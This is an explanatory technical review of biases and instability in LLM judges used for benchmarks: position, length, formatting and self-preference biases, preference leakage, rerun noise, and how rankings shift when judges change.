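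In 2026, Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far one position's share of the wins was from 50%. This position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, meaning one position won about 69% of Qwen's verdicts. Newer models were generally less biased than small, cheap ones, but GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) were both more biased than GPT-4o (0.045).

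A low figure on this measure doesn't mean that order has no effect. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on a share a of pairs, picks whichever comes second on a share b, and is consistent on the rest. Ignoring ties,

$$\text{verdicts that flip} = a + b, \qquad \text{position bias} = \frac{|a-b|}{2}.$$

A judge that flips on 20% of pairs, half in each direction, therefore has a position bias of zero. Qwen 3 8B's bias of 0.192 means it flipped on at least 38% of pairs. By the same formula, GPT-4's bias in 2023 was 0.125, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 2026, although GPT-4 judged harder pairs.

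Order also matters more when the judge is less sure of the answer. The median judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges that most often identified the correct answer, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

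Running a judge again without swapping the answers won't reveal position bias. In what Norman and colleagues call a paradox, Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges but gave almost exactly the same verdicts when they repeated the test, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. This can happen because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, even though its verdicts wouldn't depend on the quality of the answers.

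Verdicts can also flip when the answers are swapped because of ordinary randomness in the judge's output. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that such randomness alone can't explain flip rates well above 50%. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p regardless of order, two runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Across the paper's four judges, 55.4% of verdicts flipped. Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8%, as expected from a judge that chose the first answer about 88% of the time. These were compressed open models from 2024, so the best current judges probably do much better.

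Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five judges compare two identical answers, found a position bias of at most 0.04, and concluded that position bias is now negligible. But the judges of 2023 already passed that test by calling a tie every time. One of Soumik's five judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the second-largest position bias in Norman and colleagues' test, where the answers differed.

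### What judging in both orders costs

The usual correction for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments and can produce many ties. With a short judging prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties on 32.8% of Soumik's MT-Bench pairs. A prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria reduced this to 12.5%, because the verdicts conflicted less often.

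Soumik also tried the correction on LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs where one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik advises against swapping on such pairs because it discards correct verdicts.

The fall in accuracy depends on how the test counts ties. Every LLMBar item has a right answer, so a tie always counts as a mistake. Suppose that on 22% of pairs, a judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. If it judges each pair once, it will get about half of these right by luck, which adds 11 percentage points to its accuracy. Judging in both orders turns them all into ties and removes those 11 points, even though the judge hasn't changed. If ties earned half credit, the two methods would give the same expected score.

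A benchmark that compares candidates with a baseline usually gives half a point for a tie. A constant preference for the first answer then cancels out, but the gaps between models shrink. If 55.4% of verdicts flip when the order is reversed and a candidate wins 80% of the others, its score is 0.554 × 0.5 + 0.446 × 0.8, or about 63%. Putting the answers in random order, as AlpacaEval does, gives the same score on average for half the price. But it can't show which verdicts depended on the order, so it is a poor choice for anyone who needs to rely on single verdicts.

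### Longer answers

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list in front of the old one, so that a list of five items, for example, became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

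Norman and colleagues measured length bias differently, as the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias is now much less of a practical concern, at least with their judging prompt.

Experiments that changed length directly found larger effects. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) added the same harmless filler text to answers from LLMBar. The filler affected 54.7% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 13% of those from four MiniMax models, though some of that 13% might have changed on a rerun anyway. One of the four, MiniMax M2.7, had a correlation of only 0.0004 in Norman and colleagues' test.

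Soumik used 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. The last column shows the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Correlation between length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
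| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

With 50 pairs, these scores have a margin of error of up to about 0.27, so only the first two judges clearly preferred the longer answer. Readers might also find some of the added explanation useful. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, and every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. That preference is correct, so a judge that often picks longer answers isn't necessarily biased.

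A correlation between length and verdicts can give a different result from a padding test because the correlation averages over many different pairs. A judge might favour longer answers to requests for an explanation and shorter answers to simple factual questions. If the test set contained equal numbers of both, the correlation could be zero even though length influenced every verdict. Padding an answer changes only its length, so a padding test can detect an influence that cancels out in the average.

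Even so, correlations this close to zero are odd. Surface features alone partly predict people's votes on MT-Bench. If length is one of those features, a judge that usually agrees with people should show some correlation with length, even if it is unbiased. The calculation may be responsible. For example, if it used verdicts from both answer orders without swapping the lengths to match, the two sets of verdicts would cancel out. The padding and expansion tests are therefore better evidence, and they suggest that length still affects some judges a good deal.

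### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

Dubois and colleagues noticed that a model could raise its AlpacaEval score just by writing more. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

Their length correction uses a logistic regression, which adds up several influences and converts the total into a probability. For candidate m, baseline b and instruction x, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the candidate's answer is

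$$\operatorname{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{\text{length}_m-\text{length}_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big),$$

where logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function flattens out, so that each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The instruction term allows for some requests being harder for the baseline than others.

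The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the judge's preferences for all the models on the leaderboard.
2. Fit one regression to all of them to estimate each instruction's difficulty, γ.
3. Keep those difficulties fixed and estimate the other terms separately for each candidate. Adding a new model then leaves the existing scores unchanged.
4. Set the length term to zero and average the predicted preferences over the 805 instructions.

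In a made-up benchmark with two instructions, the candidate has a model term of −0.40 and a length coefficient φ of 1. On the first instruction, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76.

| | Model | Length | Instruction | Predicted preference | With length set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1, candidate's answer longer | −0.40 | +0.76 | +0.50 | 70% | 52% |
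| Instruction 2, equal lengths | −0.40 | 0 | −0.50 | 29% | 29% |
| Win rate | | | | 50% | 41% |

The candidate seemed as good as the baseline, but only because of its longer answer to the first instruction.

On the real benchmark, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Models that wrote short answers gained most. For example, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. Spearman's rho with the Arena's ranking increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Among models less than two points apart, the corrected ranking agreed with the Arena's slightly less than the uncorrected one did, so the correction seems to help more with large differences between models than with small ones.

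The regression also doesn't distinguish between the reasons longer answers do better. If a candidate's longer answers win because they cover more of what the user asked, part of that deserved advantage goes into the length term and disappears from the score. A developer could also inflate the score by truncating answers their model would have lost with anyway, so that the regression attributed the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues limit this by keeping the length coefficient close to zero unless the evidence for it is strong.

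### Formatting and tone

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed Arena-Hard's judging prompt to ask for separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness as well as an overall verdict. Across the models they tested, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and only 0.11 with conciseness.

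These correlations don't prove that style determined the overall verdict. The same judge gave all the scores in one reply, so it may have rated an answer's style higher because it already preferred that answer. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers altered one model's answers in different ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone reduced the model's score by 96% and compressing the answers reduced it by 63%. Changing an important fact in every answer reduced it by only 13%.

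Feuer and colleagues take this to mean that judges give style more weight than accuracy. But GPT-4o-mini may just have lacked the knowledge to spot many of the errors. People might dislike the sarcastic answers as much as the judge did, since the instructions asked for an "obnoxious and irritating" tone, but the experiment had no human comparison. Whatever the reason, a model that stated falsehoods politely would have done well on this test.

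In 2026, Soumik tested judges on pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, with the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, lists and bold text). On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for formatting of these five but the lowest position bias of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, so we can infer little about a judge's other biases from a test for one.

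Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The human sample is very small, but the largest gaps are hard to explain by chance. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict helped somewhat, reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.76 to 0.60.

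Arena-Hard's style control applies the idea behind AlpacaEval's length correction to formatting as well. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model that turns verdicts into scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \operatorname{logistic}\Big(\beta_i-\beta_j+\sum_k \phi_k d_k\Big).$$

Each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold passages, and each φ is the estimated effect of that feature on the verdict. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths β, as if the answers did not differ on these features. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each candidate, while style control estimates one set of effects for all the models together. Style control can also remove deserved advantages, since a well-chosen table can be part of what makes an answer good. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the adjusted scores.

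### Does a judge favour its own answers?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. Both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers had too little data to say whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

A model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. A neutral panel of three other models gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 54.5%. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. By the panel's standard, Qwen underrated itself and Llama overrated itself, although the two models' scores alone would suggest slight self-preference by Qwen.

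Chen, Wang and colleagues measure self-preference as the gap between a judge's verdict on its own answers and a panel's verdict on them. The gap was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the family, and 2.1 points for the 14B version, so they recommend larger judges. However, a judge that can't tell good answers from bad can also show a large gap, even if it doesn't favor its own answers. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners at random, it will give itself 50% of the wins, a gap of 42 points.

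Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how much probability the judge gave to its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with another model's, which was also worse than the competitor's, and measured the probability the judge gave to the replacement. They count only the extra probability given to the judge's own answer as self-preference. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval questions, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

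| Judge | Probability given to its own worse answer | Probability given to another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest judges were almost guessing, no matter who had written the answer. The larger ones made far fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own answers. The control therefore reverses the earlier conclusion that self-preference shrinks with size.

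Across all the tests, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. A well-known 2024 experiment had found self-preference in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on news summaries, but with the control, both models favoured other models' worse summaries over their own. The control isn't perfect, because two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. Another limitation is that most of the judges were open models from 2024 or earlier.

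Another way to remove the effect of quality is to have several judges assess the same answers. Awuni and colleagues did this with four families of models, and no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge gave answers from the Qwen family 62.0% of the available points, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. Each of the four families scored between 3.4 and 8.4 points higher with a judge from the same family. Comparing each judge's scores for the different families would have been misleading. That comparison made Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

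The average gain of 6.7 points is large compared with the median gap of 1.1 points between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval leaderboard in May 2026. It may understate the preference, since more than half of the verdicts flipped when the answer order changed and so counted as ties. Familiarity could explain part of the preference. Judges gave each token about twice the probability, on average, when the text came from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. But this doesn't show that familiarity caused the preference, because good writing might also be easier for a judge to predict.

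*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar pattern with medical questions. Eight judges each ranked eight answers without knowing who had written them. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did, though one of the two was usually the judge's own. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers when the prompt asked only for a ranking by overall quality, with no criteria.

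Some models seem to prefer other models' answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated almost equally. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine favoured others'. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, but chose any given answer 43.4% of the time when two other models had written the pair. This difference gave it the highest self-preference score, +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229.

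This comparison does not remove general preferences for style or length, although the researchers say it does. A judge that favors lists and writes a lot of them will choose its own answers more often than average, even if it rates anyone else's lists just as highly. The cause hardly matters for a leaderboard, because the judge's own model gains either way, but it matters for choosing a remedy, since correcting for style would help only if style is the cause. Chen, Wang and colleagues found some evidence that it is. When they had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, the gap for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

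Yang, Hu and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. Their judges chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority choice became the verdict. This reduced bias by only 31.5% on average.

### Judges and the models they helped to train

Developers often train new models on answers written by an established one. If the established model is then used as a judge, it might favour the new model because its answers resemble the judge's own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then used the three original models to judge the trained copies.

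Their score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of the win rates both judges give that student. It is the difference between the two, as a percentage of the average. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge's student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. Both judges grade the same answers, so differences in quality can't produce a high score. The table shows the average scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

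| How the judge is related to the student's teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| The teacher was itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero when the two judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, perhaps because these models have similar preferences. The effect can appear only where the judges' preferences differ. It grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

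The judges couldn't recognise their own students' answers much better than chance. Yet the answers did contain traces of the teacher, because a small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from in 82.4% of cases. Removing distinctive style from the GPT-4o and Gemini students' answers cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting cut it to 9.8%. Much of the preference for related models may therefore be a preference for a familiar style.

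Related judges are hard to avoid because few developers disclose where their training data came from. Li, Sun and colleagues tested several corrections on pairs of answers that people had already judged, where one answer came from a model trained on GPT output. Without correction, GPT-4's errors as a judge favoured that model by 17.8 points. Neither modifying the prompt nor paraphrasing the answers helped, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the figure only to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

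## How much do scores change when the judge is rerun or replaced?

To measure the effect of changing the judge, researchers first need to know how much one judge's scores vary when it is rerun under the same conditions. If a candidate model scores 62% with one judge and 60% with another, the first judge might also have given it 60% on another run.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same verdict

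A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. At a temperature above zero, the program picks the next token partly at random, while at zero it always takes the most probable one. In principle, a fixed snapshot at temperature zero should therefore return the same reply to the same prompt every time, and many developers assume that it does.

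Models hosted by a provider often don't behave this way. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, draws three likely reasons from earlier work. One is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions inside the model.

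Scores may also change between reruns because many large models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, and the choice can depend on which other requests are in the batch. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware, which may not give identical results. Customers can't see or control how their requests are batched or which hardware runs them.

These effects change the probabilities only slightly, so they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. But a judge usually writes an explanation before its verdict, and a single different word near the start can lead to a different explanation. If the two answers are close in quality, the verdict may change too. Ayyagari measured how often verdicts changed but couldn't inspect the hosted models, so the experiment doesn't show which of these effects caused the changes.

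### How often a verdict changes

Ayyagari, who works at Google, used four judges on Google's cloud platform: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten candidate models each answered the prompts from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 once. Each judge then graded the stored answers ten times at temperature zero. Ayyagari requested the judges by model name rather than by dated snapshot, but the version number the platform reported did not change.

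The main measure is test-retest disagreement, the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same item. If a judge picks the candidate in seven runs and the baseline in three, 21 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, or 47%. The table averages this over all items. MT-Bench has no pairwise verdicts, so its column shows how often the comparison of two models' ratings on one first-turn question changes between runs, for example from a lead to a tie.

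| Judge | Arena-Hard v0.1 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

(Ayyagari stopped Sonnet 4.6's AlpacaEval run early to save money.)

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, a random pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time, and half of these comparisons split seven to three or closer. The unstable verdicts were mostly toss-ups rather than steady verdicts with one stray exception. The other judges' runs disagreed about as often on their own unstable comparisons, but the number of such comparisons varied by judge.

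Haiku's disagreement rate was about a fortieth of Sonnet 4.5's, but the real difference may be smaller. Providers sometimes answer a repeated request with a stored copy of the earlier reply, which would make a judge look more consistent than it is. Ayyagari didn't turn this feature off, and it may have affected some judges more than others.

The choice of opponent probably mattered too. In the main experiment, the judges compared every candidate's Arena-Hard answers with those of GPT-4-0314, an early-2023 model that many of these candidates should beat easily. In a pilot on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Haiku compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with Flash-Lite. Haiku's disagreement rate was 2.9%, more than 20 times as high as in the main experiment. The pilot also used a looser output format, so the opponent may not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer comparing two similar models should expect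 less stable verdicts than the table shows.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether judges are less consistent when answers are close in quality. They collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. Six models of very different ability wrote the easy set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers in the hard set. The judges' verdicts were roughly three times as inconsistent on the hard set, where even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory verdicts on nearly a quarter of pairs. They showed each pair once in each order, so these figures combine random variation with position bias and aren't comparable with Ayyagari's.

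Judges vary much more when their temperature is above zero. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench's pairwise comparisons with random sampling on. The most consistent model, Qwen 3 32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. On each remaining item, at least two of the three pairs of runs must have disagreed, so on average two runs disagreed on at least 26% of items.

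Haldar and Hockenmaier nonetheless advise against turning sampling off, because they found that doing so made judges less accurate. Their evidence is weak, because it comes from a different task, deciding whether a summary was faithful to an article, and because the drop in accuracy, 0.2 to 0.7 points, was no larger for each judge than the ordinary variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs had a larger effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

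### What reruns do to scores and rankings

A benchmark score averages hundreds of verdicts, so most of the random changes cancel out. If two runs disagree on a share f of n items, and changes on different items are independent, the judge alone gives the score a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}}.$$

This ignores ties. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, f is 0.0494 and n is 500, which gives a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about one point. A developer who changed nothing and reran the benchmark could therefore easily see a one-point gain.

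The choice of prompts adds more error to the scores than the judge does. For a model with a win rate near 50%, 500 prompts give a standard error of about 2.2 points, three times the judge's contribution. Rerunning the judge on the same prompts can't reduce this error.

Ayyagari's results fit this calculation. With every judge, the same candidate came first in all ten runs, and no candidate switched between beating the baseline and losing to it. The lack of switches is limited evidence of stability, since a candidate with a 40% win rate would need to gain ten points to reach 50%.

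Models close together in the ranking did change places between runs. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and Llama 3.3 ranked higher in four of the ten runs with Gemini as the judge. This is close to the formula's prediction that a gap of 0.3 points reverses in about a third of runs. On Arena-Hard, Gemini's top three and top five were the same models in every run, but the models in Sonnet 4.5's top three differed between two runs more often than not. Across whole rankings, the average Kendall's tau between two Arena-Hard runs of the same judge ranged from 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.98 for Haiku. On average, a rerun therefore reversed about two of the 45 pairs of models with Sonnet 4.5 and fewer than one with Haiku.

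To find out how many ranks were reliable, Ayyagari repeatedly drew a new sample of prompts from the benchmark, picked one of the judge's ten runs at random for each prompt, and recalculated the scores. If the higher-ranked of two neighbouring models stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of these samples, Ayyagari counted the pair as indistinguishable. A ranking of ten models has nine such pairs, and the table shows how many were indistinguishable when only the prompts varied, when only the judge's runs varied, and when both varied.

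| Benchmark and judge | Prompts vary | Runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The judge's noise alone could leave the order of up to four pairs of models uncertain, but the small number of prompts had already made almost all of those pairs uncertain. The noise added a pair in only one of the seven cases, so a perfectly consistent judge would have left nearly as many ranks in doubt. Ayyagari concludes that gaps of less than 3 points on Arena-Hard or 0.2 points on MT-Bench don't show that one model is better. These thresholds depend on the ten models tested, and a more varied group would have fewer models with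 similar scores.

### A steady judge can still be wrong

Low test-retest disagreement shows only that a judge gives similar scores each time it is run. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with nine human raters on the same 300 answers, scored from 0 to 100. Each model scored the answers three times.

Llama was more consistent than Qwen when rerun, but less accurate. It gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, compared with 92.3% for Qwen. Both judges' scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama also scored the answers 23 points too high on average, compared with about 10 points for Qwen.

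The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so disagreement among the raters doesn't explain these low correlations. People rarely agree that closely on open-ended answers, which suggests that these were unusually easy to grade. All 300 came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a tiny model by current standards, and many were probably obviously good or bad. That makes the judges' failure more striking, but we can learn little from it about how larger judges score answers from modern assistants.

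The two judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, more strongly than either set did with the human scores, so the judges must have shared some errors. A new judge that reproduces an old judge's scores may therefore be making the same mistakes.

### Replacing the judge while keeping the answers

In Ayyagari's experiment, changing the judge moved MT-Bench scores far more than rerunning it did. The mean score across the ten candidates was 9.58 with Gemini, 8.33 with Sonnet 4.5, 7.90 with Haiku and 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6. The 1.94-point gap between the highest and lowest means is larger than the 1.55-point gap between GPT-3.5 (7.94) and Vicuna-13B (6.39) on the original leaderboard. An unannounced switch from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 as the judge would have lowered the average score by 0.69 with no change in the candidates' answers.

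A shift like this doesn't necessarily change the ranking, but it means scores from different papers can be compared only if the papers used the same judge. A generous judge can also leave little room on the scale to separate good answers from excellent ones, as Gemini did with an average score of 9.58 out of 10.

The next table therefore compares the judges' rankings of the ten candidate models. A tau of 0.64, for example, means that two judges put about eight of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders ((1 − 0.64)/2 × 45 ≈ 8).

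| Judges compared | Arena-Hard: tau | Pairs reversed | AlpacaEval 2: tau | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 8 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 13 | – | – |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 10 | – | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 5 | – | – |

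On Arena-Hard, replacing the judge reversed the order of 3 to 13 pairs in the ranking, while rerunning the same judge usually reversed at most 2. Even replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 reversed about 5. On AlpacaEval, replacing the judge changed the ranking hardly more than rerunning it did.

A flaw in the experiment may explain part of this difference. Ayyagari limited the candidates' answers to 2,048 tokens, which cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers but hardly any of the AlpacaEval ones. One judge might penalise an unfinished answer heavily while another grades only the part that was written. The lowest tau, 0.42, is also very uncertain because it comes from only ten models, and a correlation of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

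Ayyagari also listed 15 results that one might expect, such as a company's flagship model beating its budget version, and checked whether the judges confirmed them. With Gemini alone, 12 of the 15 held in all ten runs. Only eight held in every run of every judge, partly because more runs give each result more chances to fail. When a result only had to hold in most of a judge's runs, 13 held with Gemini and ten held with all the judges, so for three of the results Gemini confirmed, at least one other judge disagreed.

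One of these was the comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.1, on Arena-Hard. Opus 4.5 won in all ten of Gemini's runs, but in only five of Haiku's and four of each Sonnet's. The choice between Gemini and a Claude judge would therefore have determined whether someone reported clear progress or a near tie. In another case, Gemini always ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, while the three Claude judges always ranked it below. Self-preference could explain this, but so could the unfinished answers.

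The experiment has other limits. Ayyagari ran everything on a single cloud platform, so the differences in stability between judges may partly reflect how that platform serves each model. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget available, and a larger one might have made its scores more or less stable. Every comparison showed the baseline's answer first, so a judge with a strong position bias would have scored every candidate too high or too low. On MT-Bench, the judges saw second-turn answers without the first turn, and their ratings of these answers varied about twice as much between runs as their ratings of first-turn answers. The mean scores of 7.64 to 9.58 include these second-turn ratings.

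### Is a newer or larger judge a better one?

Benchmark builders usually replace a judge because a better model has come out. Yang and colleagues, who also ran the filler-text test on LLMBar, tested whether newer and larger models are more accurate judges. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They also included two other recent models, GLM-5.1 and MiMo-V2-Pro, for reference.

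The researchers used four collections of human judgments: the 419 pairs of answers in LLMBar, the 894 pairs in PandaLM on a wide range of instructions, 1,997 votes from Chatbot Arena, and 200 answers to technical questions from Judge's Verdict, each graded on a three-level scale. The table shows the share of items on which each judge matched the human label.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
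|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | MiMo-V2-Pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Qwen3 32B is nearly 19 times the size of Qwen3 1.7B, yet it did no better on PandaLM or Judge's Verdict. No judge led on all four datasets, so the best judge depends on the kind of answers being graded.

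Yang and colleagues tested all 18 steps from one model to the next on the three pairwise datasets. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a reliable gain only in the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on LLMBar (from 46.3% to 61.7%) and the Arena votes. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points on any of these datasets.

These tests can't rule out smaller improvements, because on 419 pairs they would usually miss a real gain of two points. Several small gains could add up to a useful one. Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar, for example, rose by about six points from 4 to 32 billion parameters, though neither of the two steps was significant alone. There was also no strong reason to expect the MiniMax releases to improve as judges, since they came close together and the company developed the series mainly for work as agents.

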